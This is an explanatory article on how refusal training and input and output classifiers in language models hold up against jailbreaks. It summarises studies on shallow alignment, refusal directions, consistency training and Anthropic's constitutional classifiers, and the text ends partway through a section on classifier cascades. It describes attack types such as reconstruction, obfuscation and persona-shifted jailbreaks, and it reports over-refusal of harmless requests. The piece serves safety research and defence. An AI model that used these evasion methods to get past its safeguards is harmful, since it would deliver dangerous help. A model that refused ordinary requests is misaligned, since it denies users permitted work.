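# How well refusal training and output filtering in language models withstand circumvention

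## What refusals and filters are meant to stop

A large language model is a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to answer what users type. Current models can explain, translate, write computer code and carry out long technical tasks with little supervision. Much of that skill can also be used for harm, and the company running the model rarely knows who is using it. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are measures that make a model harder to misuse. Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. Filtering uses classifiers, automated checks that may be separate from the model or built into it. They score a request or an answer for harm and can block it. Developers also limit who may use their strongest models and monitor what people do with them.

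A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to prevent, and a bypass is one successful attempt. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that full robustness to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any AI model. The remaining questions are about degree, mainly how much work a bypass takes and what the person gets from it.

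### The path of a request

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A classifier scores the request before the model answers. If the score is high enough, the system blocks the request. What happens next depends on the product. In Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, the system notifies the user and passes a blocked cybersecurity request to an older, less capable model.

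If the user words the request so that the classifier scores it as harmless, the text reaches the main model, which should decline because of its refusal training. Some developers vary the strictness of this step by user. OpenAI explains in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it makes its GPT-6 Astra model refuse a broader range of risky cyber requests from accounts it assesses as higher risk.

If the model complies with a harmful request anyway, a classifier can still score the answer as the model writes it and cut it off. Checking the answer has an advantage over checking the prompt, because it is easier to disguise a request for ransomware than to disguise working ransomware. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested more than 30 advanced systems since 2023, lists this kind of monitoring among the most common safeguards.

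The last check comes after the conversation is over. Analysts and automated tools search stored traffic for patterns of misuse, close accounts and study any jailbreak that worked. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* gives this as the reason the company keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days, a policy with "real costs" for its business. Later review cannot take back an answer that a user has already read, but it can stop the same person from getting more and give the developer material for a better classifier.

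Not every system has all four checks, and the checks that exist have gaps. AISI found that some models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

### Who the safeguards are for

Some people who try to get around these limits are merely curious. They want to see whether the chatbot will produce something forbidden, or they try a trick they found online. Their success does little harm, though they may spread a working technique to people with worse intentions.

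A more serious worry is the determined novice, who wants to do grave harm but lacks the training. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the other tools available. AISI measured it by asking people without a scientific background to write laboratory protocols for viral recovery, a procedure in virology. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), compared with a group that had only the internet. If one in five of the internet group had succeeded, for example, this ratio would mean that a little over half of the model group did. A feasible protocol is still some way from a finished experiment, and further still from a weapon, though AISI says that novices with a language model have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies.

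Experts need less help than novices and can do more with it. Anthropic makes this distinction in its chemical and biological assessments. A model at its "CB-1" level could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at "CB-2" could substitute for the scarce expert talent that limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5.1, which is available only to vetted users, at CB-1, though "with some uncertainty".

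Refusals and filters are meant to stop well-funded groups, including states, as well as lone experts. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Such groups can pay people to spend weeks on a bypass, and they know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. They already have laboratories and specialists, but Anthropic judged that without safeguards, Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, could still significantly help them.

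Skill at the harmful task and skill at jailbreaking are separate. Someone who jailbreaks models as a hobby may get past a classifier that stops a trained virologist, yet have no laboratory experience. Anthropic scores the two skills separately in a draft scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks, and adds a score for how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. The last score matters because people can use a published jailbreak without being skilled at jailbreaking themselves.

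### Why biology, chemistry and cyber come first

Developers put their strongest protection around biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. People also misuse language models for fraud and harassment, but the worst outcomes in those three fields are far more severe, and the models are already good at the work. AISI reported that by 2025 the best models scored up to 60% above its baseline of PhD-level experts on open-ended biology questions, and almost 90% above experts on troubleshooting laboratory work. Progress in cybersecurity has been even faster. AISI first saw a model complete an expert-level cyber task in 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI rated Astra "Critical", the first of its models to reach that level. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction.

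These fields are hard to guard because the dangerous knowledge is also useful, a problem developers call dual use. Anthropic gives two examples. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on toxic components of snake venom. The company at first dealt with the problem bluntly, launching Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

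It did not treat cybersecurity the same way, since the people who defend computer systems need to look for flaws every day. Anthropic instead sorts cyber requests into four classes:

| Class of request | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block, until Anthropic can better confine access to trustworthy users |
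| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

The blocking in the third row is deliberate. A classifier cannot perfectly separate harmful requests from harmless ones, so the developer sets a stricter cut-off that misses fewer harmful requests but also blocks some acceptable ones. The safety margin is the band of probably harmless requests that this stricter cut-off blocks.

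A false positive is a harmless request or answer that the system blocks, and a false negative is a harmful one that it misses. Because harmful requests are rare, even a low false-positive rate can block more harmless requests than harmful ones. If ten of 10,000 requests are harmful, and a classifier catches nine of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it blocks about 100 harmless requests to stop those nine. The 100 may well include a student's question about how a virus enters a cell. Developers can reduce false positives with better classifiers. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained its biology classifier, and in the company's tests the number of biology requests that the system diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%.

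### What a jailbreak unlocks

The safety margin is also why two people can disagree about whether the same bypass means anything has gone wrong. Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how far past the cut-off they reach.

A minor jailbreak gets the user only material in the safety margin, which the classifier normally blocks as a precaution. Anthropic classifies as minor a technique that Amazon researchers found in June 2026, which got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic has an obvious interest in classifying the jailbreak as minor, and the US government, after learning of the same report, imposed export controls that took Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks. Still, the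 comparison with weaker models is the right kind of evidence because it bears directly on uplift.

A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour that the developer wants to prevent. For example, one peculiar phrasing might get the model to comply with the ransomware request from earlier, but not with a follow-up request for a way to deliver the software to victims. Serious attacks usually take several steps, so a narrow jailbreak is of limited use to an attacker, and Anthropic rates most of them as low to moderate in severity. Under its draft scale, Anthropic can raise the rating when a single output is dangerous enough by itself, such as a critical and previously unknown flaw in widely used software.

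A universal jailbreak is one technique that works across most or all harmful requests in a domain. Developers fear this kind most because an attacker can use it to get answers for every step of a plan. Each test sets its own threshold for how much a technique must unlock to count as universal. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by the time it published its report, which covers models released up to October 2025. These jailbreaks reliably drew out forbidden information about as accurate as the answers of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Anthropic said at the end of June 2026 that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

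News reports rarely make these distinctions. SecurityWeek reported in *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 by prompting alone, days after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. Settling such a dispute requires knowing what the technique got the model to do and whether the same help was available elsewhere.

The baseline for that comparison changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that was disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak with the same output would score zero for uplift today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

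Safeguards also need to be reliable because an attacker can keep trying. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that obtain the harmful content sought, so if ten of a tester's 200 attempts work, the rate is 5%. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of working, twenty attempts would give a 64% chance of at least one success. Some of the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) account for this persistence. When n attempts are allowed, the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all of them.

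### Two questions

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could give serious help with grave harm if its safeguards were absent or bypassed. Safeguard tests measure what it takes to get past those safeguards. Most arguments about safeguards concern one of these questions or confuse the two. OpenAI reports the results separately, in Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports, and an internal advisory group reviews both before it recommends whether to release a model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold is not released until safeguards sufficiently reduce the associated risks.

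The tests need opposite set-ups. In a capability test, a refusal looks the same as an inability, so testers try to keep safeguards from interfering. This is part of elicitation, which means getting the best performance a model is capable of in a test. Astra scored 48% on one set of questions about failed biology experiments, and 63% after OpenAI adjusted for the questions the model had refused. Both scores are above OpenAI's expert threshold of 36%, but a model closer to the threshold could have appeared safe only because it refused to answer. For some of the most sensitive biology tests, OpenAI therefore uses a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the trained refusals. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra's biological abilities, also ran its capability tests with the production classifiers switched off.

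Safeguard tests need the protections in place, and readers need to know which ones were active. The jailbreak tests in the same system card cover the main model without its production classifiers, so they measure one layer of the defence. Other safeguard tests use red-teaming, in which people or automated systems make authorised attempts to defeat the safeguards to find weaknesses. These tests may measure how often attacks succeed or how much labour they take. AISI needed ten minutes of an expert's time to find and apply a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on one system, and more than seven hours on another released six months later. Neither figure measures how dangerous the answers were. AISI warns that a model can comply with a harmful request but give information that is wrong or that a novice could not use.

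A model's general capability is a poor predictor of how well it resists attacks. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a standard test of general capability, with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition. Capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much effort and money each developer puts into building and testing its defences.

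## How refusal training works and why it can fail

A language model has no tendency to refuse at first. In its first stage of training, it learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a vast amount of text. The result, called a base model, usually continues whatever text it receives. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared two versions of Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta. The base version gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions, while the chat version, which had gone through refusal training, gave none.

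Refusal training works well when people ask directly, but it can fail when they ask in some other way. Researchers have several explanations, the first of which concerns what the training rewards.

### How developers train refusals

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy example answers, some of them refusals. They then train it on preferences between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model is trained to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation uses the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model. With AI feedback, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, another model judges the answers against written principles. All these methods train the model towards the preferred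 answers, so they reinforce refusals when the judge, whether a person or a model, prefers them.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) identifies a weakness in this arrangement. The labels are based on written rules that the model never sees, so it has to infer them from examples. It also has to answer immediately, without time to reason about borderline cases.

OpenAI's remedy was to teach the model the policy itself. The company first trains a model to be helpful and to write out its reasoning before answering, using no safety data. It then gives the model requests with the relevant policy text placed before each one, records the reasoning and answers, and deletes the policy text from the records. A reward model with access to the policy filters out poor examples. Fine-tuning on the rest teaches the model to recall the policy when it isn't in the prompt. Finally, reinforcement learning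 rewards answers that the reward model scores as compliant. OpenAI reported that o1, which it trained this way, balanced resisting jailbreaks with answering harmless requests better than GPT-4o and rival models did.

o3, a later OpenAI model, still chose between answering and refusing, and its choice could depend on how a request sounded. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave o3 two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious.

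Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the answer instead of the request. One score, s, rates how well the answer keeps to the policy, from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance. Another score, h, rates how helpful the answer is, also from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

r = h × s

Suppose a question could serve either research or an attack. Complete instructions might score h = 1 and s = 0, which earns nothing. A bare refusal might score h = 0.1 and s = 1, which earns 0.1. A general explanation without the dangerous details might score h = 0.6 and s = 1, which earns 0.6. The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as a reason for the refusal or a safer alternative, so the model can still raise its reward when it must decline.

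Yuan and colleagues compared the two approaches on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and by 10 points on malicious ones. Its unsafe answers were also less harmful. On prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of them carried moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Those two models differ in many ways besides their safety training, so OpenAI also trained two models that differed only in that training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained answer more helpful in 30%, so the clearest gain was in helpfulness. The prompts came from ordinary traffic, so the results are weak evidence of how the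 approach holds up against someone who keeps trying to get past the safeguard. Still, the approach has spread. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of work on answers that explain a refusal and offer alternatives.

### Conflicting goals and gaps in coverage

The best-known account of why refusals fail is *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposes two causes. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe. Most requests let it do all three, but some put these goals in conflict, and nothing in the training guarantees that the model will put safety first.

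The second cause is mismatched generalisation. A model's first stage of training covers a much wider range of text than its safety training does. The model may therefore understand a request in a form that safety training did not cover, and answer it instead of refusing.

Wei and colleagues tested these ideas by building attacks based on each one and running them against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful prompts tested. They succeeded on all 32 prompts in a set drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming, which the companies' safety training should have covered best. A control experiment supports the first explanation. When the researchers kept the form of one attack but reversed the instructions that created the conflict, the restricted behaviour disappeared.

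The success rates are now mainly of historical interest, because those models are long obsolete and the researchers counted any on-topic answer as a success, accurate or not. The argument still matters because Wei and colleagues used it to predict that making models larger would not solve the problem. A conflict between goals comes from what the training rewards, so a larger model trained on the same rewards inherits it. Mismatched generalisation could get worse if a model gains new skills faster than its developer extends safety training to them.

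Newer methods partly address both causes. Safe-completion training combines helpfulness and safety in one reward, so the model practises reconciling them. A model that reasons about a written policy can apply it to a request in an unfamiliar form. In one example OpenAI published, o1 deciphered a disguised request in its reasoning, identified it as an attempt to trick the model, and refused. Mismatched generalisation would make this behaviour unlikely, but one example cannot show how far the behaviour extends.

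### Safety in the first few words

Qi and colleagues looked at where in an answer refusal training has its effect. A model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. The probability of a particular harmful answer is therefore a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(first token) × P(the rest, given the first token)

If training pushes the first factor to zero, the product is zero even if the second factor is still 1. The model then looks perfectly safe, although training has not changed what it would write after a harmful opening. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

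Several of their measurements suggest that real models come close to it. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful instructions with one of two stock refusals or apologies. When the researchers began the base model's answers with the opening words of a refusal, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase, even though it had no safety training. Across a set of harmful answers, the token probabilities of the chat and base models differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that.

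Ordinary training rarely teaches a model to stop once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers do not start helping with a crime and then refuse mid-sentence, so the examples rarely include such a recovery. Reinforcement learning does not fill this gap, because it scores answers the model itself produces. Once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training almost never penalizes it for continuing one.

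The researchers then tested whether the chat model could recover from a harmful start. When an answer already contained five harmful tokens, the model continued with harmful content in 42.1% of cases. After further training that included 256 artificial examples of answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, the rate fell to 2.8%. The model's general usefulness hardly changed. It won 49.5% of comparisons with a reference model, down from 51.8%. Two other kinds of attack also succeeded less often, but one still worked on roughly a fifth of requests. Shallowness therefore explains part of the problem, and it also helps explain how a little further training can remove refusals from a model whose weights anyone can download.

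More recent training methods can suppress unsafe content later in an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard direct preference optimisation with a staged version. Across 200 unsafe answers and three models, the staged version's total suppression of unsafe tokens was about three times as strong. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded, average suppression was 9.0 on the study's scale with staged training, compared with 3.3 with the standard method.

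### Recognising harm without refusing

A model can fail to refuse a harmful request even when its internal activity distinguishes that request from a harmless one. The model represents each token of text as a long list of numbers. Researchers can often match a concept to a direction in the space of these lists, so that moving further along the direction means more of the concept.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that one direction in each model's internal activations largely controlled refusal. Removing it mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

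This result alone does not establish whether the direction represents harm or only refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025), whose work *Minionese* (2026) summarises, found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal and showed that each could change without the other. Under some jailbreaks, the refusal signal weakens while the model's internal state still represents the request as harmful. Teaching the model more about what counts as harmful would not fix the fault in such cases, because it lies in the link between recognising harm and refusing.

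*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that as a harmful answer gets longer, the model's internal state distinguishes it more clearly from a harmless one, even though the model keeps writing. The signal is weak at the answer's own tokens but clear when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the model's turn and read the internal state there. A model with shallow refusal training may therefore have the information it needs to stop but not use it.

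The single-direction account has since proved to be a simplification. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, examined 11 sets of prompts that included dangerous requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. Each set had its own refusal direction, and the similarity between two directions was typically only 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical. Yet strengthening any of these directions had nearly the same effect on refusal rates, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal.

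Strengthening the refusal signal in these models made them safer, but it also made them refuse more harmless requests. Training can teach a model to distinguish harmful from harmless requests more precisely than this adjustment does, but only if the training covers those distinctions.

### What a refusal can hide

Most tests of refusal record whether the model's answer was harmful. Two studies from the second half of 2026 suggest that these tests miss a lot.

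*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, October 2026) examines how much probability a model gives to harmful answers that it did not happen to produce. Its measure, harmful reachability, is the total probability of all continuations that a judge model labels harmful. Because it is impossible to list every continuation, the researchers built a tree of the most likely ones, keeping at most two options at each step for eight tokens.

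They tested four small open models on 100 harmful requests. When each model simply chose the likeliest token at every step, none of them gave a harmful answer, so the attack success rate was 0% for all four. Harmful reachability told them apart:

| Model | Attack success rate, direct request | Harmful reachability, direct request | Requests on which at least one of 18 known jailbreaks worked | Highest harmful reachability with those jailbreaks |
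|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.002 | 76.7% | 0.144 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0% | 0.004 | 100% | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 0.004 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 0.211 | 100% | 0.782 |

Mistral's figure means that about a fifth of the probability lay on harmful continuations, even though its refusal looked as firm as the others. Kapoor and colleagues also compared the measure with the models' actual answers. For each model, they sampled 100 answers to each of 540 combinations of a request and a jailbreak, and had a different judge model score them. Combinations with higher reachability tended to yield harmful answers more often, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73.

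However, reachability on direct requests poorly predicted what happened under attack. The Qwen models looked about 50 times safer than Mistral on direct requests but did worse under attack. The eight-token horizon is also short, and all four models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The method needs the model's token probabilities, which outsiders usually cannot get in full for a closed model.

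In August 2026, Park, Kim and colleagues tested the same jailbreaks on models under different conditions (*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*). Companies that build on a language model usually give it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that might assign it a role or a tone of voice. Park and colleagues prepared jailbreaks against seven open models with default settings, then ran the same jailbreaks after adding one of five system prompts that described a personality and had nothing to do with safety.

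In 18 of 21 model-attack pairs, at least one personality made the attack more successful. In the most extreme case, the attack success rate on Llama 2 7B rose from 2% to 58%. Personalities could also make attacks less successful, and the success rate of one attack on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% to as low as 2%. Without a jailbreak, the models refused every harmful request under every system prompt. Everyday job roles had similar effects, changing one model's attack success rate from 14% to between 4% and 64%, depending on the role.

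Park and colleagues linked these shifts to the kind of internal feature that Arditi and colleagues described. They fitted a direction that separated successful jailbreaks from failed ones, and a system prompt's average position along it correlated at 0.94 with the attack success rate. That figure overstates the support for the explanation, because the researchers fitted the direction to results from the same six settings. For the job roles, which they had not used in the fitting, the correlation was 0.61. They do not claim that the feature causes the failures.

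The same instability appears with harmless requests. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) wrote roughly 10,000 harmless prompts, grouped into clusters that each expressed one intent in several wordings. They then compared every refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the model had accepted. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused just under 5% of the prompts, but Mistral was far less consistent. By the study's measure, 41% of Mistral's refusals sharply contradicted how it had treated near-identical wordings, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's.

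### Training for the same answer to the same intent

A change of wording or role can undo a refusal. Consistency training addresses this by teaching the model to ignore such changes. It treats a jailbreak as a failure of invariance, in which the answer changes even though the intent of the request does not.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, start with two copies of one model. The teacher copy, which stays fixed, sees a harmful request in plain form. The student copy sees the same request inside a jailbreak and writes an answer. For each token of that answer, the training compares

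log P(token), student with the jailbreak − log P(token), teacher with the plain request

and adjusts the student to shrink the average difference. If the student gives a compliant token a probability of 0.8 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the difference is about 4.4, a heavy penalty. If both give it 0.8, the difference is zero. No one has to write a model answer, because the teacher's ordinary refusal sets the standard.

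Earlier consistency training had the student copy a fixed set of the teacher's answers. The new method is called "on-policy" because the student learns from answers it has just written, so the training follows its behaviour as it changes.

Han and colleagues tested two forms of consistency training, an earlier one and an on-policy one, on three small models. They trained the models on 100 harmful requests paired with jailbreaks and tested them on 100 others. Existing jailbreaks succeeded 32% to 38% of the time before this training, and 4% of the time or less after either form. The researchers then trained a separate attacking model against each defence. Its attacks succeeded on 97% of the test requests against models without consistency training, about 5% after the earlier form, and close to none after the on-policy form. The earlier form also reduced one model's accuracy on three tests of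 general ability to single digits, while the on-policy form preserved much more of that ability.

These are the best results in this section against an attacker that adapts to the defence, but the attacker was a seven-billion-parameter model with a fixed number of attempts, and a patient human expert is a harder test. The method also depends on the teacher refusing the plain request. The researchers compared it only with other consistency training, so whether it works better than preference training is unknown.

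Consistency training requires someone to decide which differences between two prompts should not change the model's answer. This is easy when a request for malware is wrapped in a role-play, because the role-play should make no difference. It is harder in biology and cybersecurity, where context sometimes should change the answer, since the same question may come from a vaccine laboratory or from someone planning an attack. Consistency training cannot resolve these cases because it depends on the trainer already knowing the intent.

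### Do more capable models refuse more reliably?

In AISI's testing, more capable models tended to resist jailbreaks slightly better, but the trend was much too weak to rely on. Xander Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's testing, put the R squared between capability and resistance at 0.097, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.31. This gives little support to the hope, once held by many researchers, that jailbreaks would fade as models became capable enough to recognize them.

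Davies's most persuasive evidence that developers' effort matters more than capability comes from a single model, which his team took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The model's capability was the same in both cases, but its developer had protected more heavily against biological misuse. Davies called the capability benchmark flawed, and he spoke in December 2025, before the release of Fable 5 and Astra, so the exact figure may not hold for current models.

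In studies of small models, larger size and newer release offered little protection against attacks. Kapoor and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B was no more robust than a version about a fifth of its size. Park and colleagues found that one attack, at default settings, succeeded on 2% of requests to Llama 2 7B and on 90% of requests to the newer and more capable Llama 3.1 8B. Some of Llama 2's resistance may come from general caution, though, because Anonto and colleagues found that its 7B version refused 59% of their harmless prompts. More capable models did not always refuse fewer harmless requests. OpenAI's o3 refused 8.15% of them, compared with 3.81% for the much weaker GPT-4o mini.

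Greater capability helps when developers train a model to use it for safety. Reasoning about a written policy requires a model that reasons well, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that safe-completion training especially suits stronger models because GPT-5 learned it so effectively. But stronger models also have more abilities for safety training to cover, and Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

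## How input and output classifiers work

A classifier only has to decide whether a piece of text is harmful, while a chat model has to be both useful and safe. The developer can train the classifier for that one task and replace it without retraining the chat model. Like a model trained to refuse, a classifier can miss harmful text in forms its training did not cover.

The best-documented design comes from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of classifiers, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. A year later, Anthropic published a redesign that replaced most of the original parts but kept the training method.

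### From written rules to training examples

Training starts from a "constitution", a list of written rules about which content to allow and which to block. For a classifier aimed at chemical weapons, the harmful list included acquiring restricted chemicals and scaling up their production. The harmless list included high-school chemistry and the properties of household products. It also included crimes unrelated to chemical weapons, such as phishing, because this classifier was not meant to block them.

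A version of Claude without trained refusals then writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. The researchers create more examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Finally, they add harmless questions written by contractors.

Because the training examples come from the rules, Anthropic can change what a classifier blocks by rewriting the rules and repeating the process. When it retrained Fable 5's biology classifier, Anthropic consulted experts, described benign uses of biology in much more detail, and generated new training data from the revised rules.

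Training on examples made from the harmless rules helped the classifiers catch attacks. Sharma and colleagues trained one set of classifiers without these examples, keeping only the general stock of harmless text, and found that including the examples improved robustness by more than 40%. This is probably because developers limit how many harmless requests a classifier may block. If a classifier confuses household chemistry with weapons chemistry, the harmless questions it blocks count towards that limit, and the developer has to make it more lenient towards everything else.

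Adding more attacks to the training data did not always help. The researchers left automatically generated attacks out of the chemical-weapons classifier's training data because the supposedly harmless examples that came with them were too close to the harmful categories. They also got better results starting from a base model than from a chat model. They suspect that a chat model's safety training instills a broader definition of harm, such as treating any discussion of explosives as dangerous, which interferes with the narrower definition in the rules.

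### Checking the request and the answer

The input classifier is a language model that receives the user's whole message inside a template describing the task, and the next word it predicts is its classification. It learns to block users' attempts to set up a code with the model, since the output classifier might not be able to decode the answer.

Users expect to see an answer as the model writes it, so the output classifier has the harder task of judging an incomplete answer. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

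Suppose an answer has T tokens, and let y be 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. After t tokens the classifier gives an estimate, p(t). Training minimises

loss = sum over t of [gap between p(t) and y] + λ × [error in predicting the next token]

The gap is measured with cross-entropy, a standard measure equal to −log p(t) for a harmful answer and −log(1 − p(t)) for a harmless one. For a harmful answer, an estimate of 0.9 gives a gap of about 0.1, and an estimate of 0.1 gives a gap of about 2.3. The second term maintains the classifier's general language ability, and λ sets that term's weight.

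The system cannot take back a decision to stop, so whether it stops an answer depends on the highest estimate so far. If the estimates run 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 and the threshold is 0.6, the answer ends at the second token and the third estimate has no effect. Sharma and colleagues trained the classifier on that running maximum, but phased it in. Using it from the start can make training unstable because the classifier learns only from the highest-scoring token.

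An output classifier can correctly flag a harmful answer but stop it too late. To measure how often this happens, the researchers cut off blocked answers at the point where the classifier would have stopped them, then used another model to check whether the text up to that point was already harmful. It was in 117 of 10,000 jailbreak attempts (1.17%).

Other designs handle the timing differently. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) presents StreamGuard, which is trained to predict whether the likely continuations of a partial answer would be harmful. It intervened on time more often than a comparable system trained to find the point where harm begins. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that checks after each sentence. It saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens per unsafe answer, depending on the test set, compared with checking only the finished answer. A sentence gives a classifier more context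 than a single token, but the model has already written any harmful detail in that sentence by the time the classifier checks it.

### The test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts

Anthropic tested the chemical-weapons classifiers with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, all aimed at ten questions that the system was supposed to block. The researchers first removed prompts that failed to get a harmful answer even from a model with no trained refusals, because such prompts would have made any defence look good.

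A jailbreak counted as successful only if the answer addressed the original question, was not a refusal, and covered at least a quarter of the topics in an unguarded model's answer, including two distinct harmful ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the work, reports that the classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%.

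The set included many of the most effective attacks then known, so the 86% does not describe how the model handled ordinary harmful requests. The drop is still impressive, because the researchers built 5,681 of the attempts from techniques and transformations kept out of the training data. The classifiers were therefore doing more than recognising techniques they had seen in training.

The main limitation of the automated test is that its prompts were fixed in advance. A person who gets blocked can reword the prompt and try again, learning from which attempts came closest. No single technique in the test got answers to all ten questions, but a team in a public challenge that February found a universal jailbreak.

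### Judging the request and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past the two classifiers in further testing. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters a harmful request across a longer, innocent-looking text and has the model reassemble it. In an obfuscation attack, the model disguises its answer, sometimes so thoroughly that no one could interpret it without seeing the request. The original output classifier read only the answer, so it could not work out what the disguised words referred to.

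These attacks make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 49% under one attack and 32% under another. The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

An exchange classifier reads both sides of the conversation. It checks the prompt first, then checks each new batch of tokens together with the prompt as the model writes. An answer full of odd substitutions looks much more suspicious when read alongside the prompt that asked for them. A request split into scattered pieces also becomes easier to detect once the model starts putting them back together.

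The researchers had their existing input classifier process the answer as well, which required no new training method. Human testers then found serious bypasses about half as often per query, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because they found only two in the new system. The drawback was the added computation, since a fairly large classifier now had to process every answer.

### Sending only suspicious traffic to the expensive classifier

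Most conversations are obviously harmless, and a small classifier is enough to recognise them. A cascade takes advantage of this. A cheap first stage checks everything and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate and more expensive second stage. The expected cost of checking one exchange is

C = c₁ + e × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages and e is the escalation rate, the share of exchanges that the first stage passes on.

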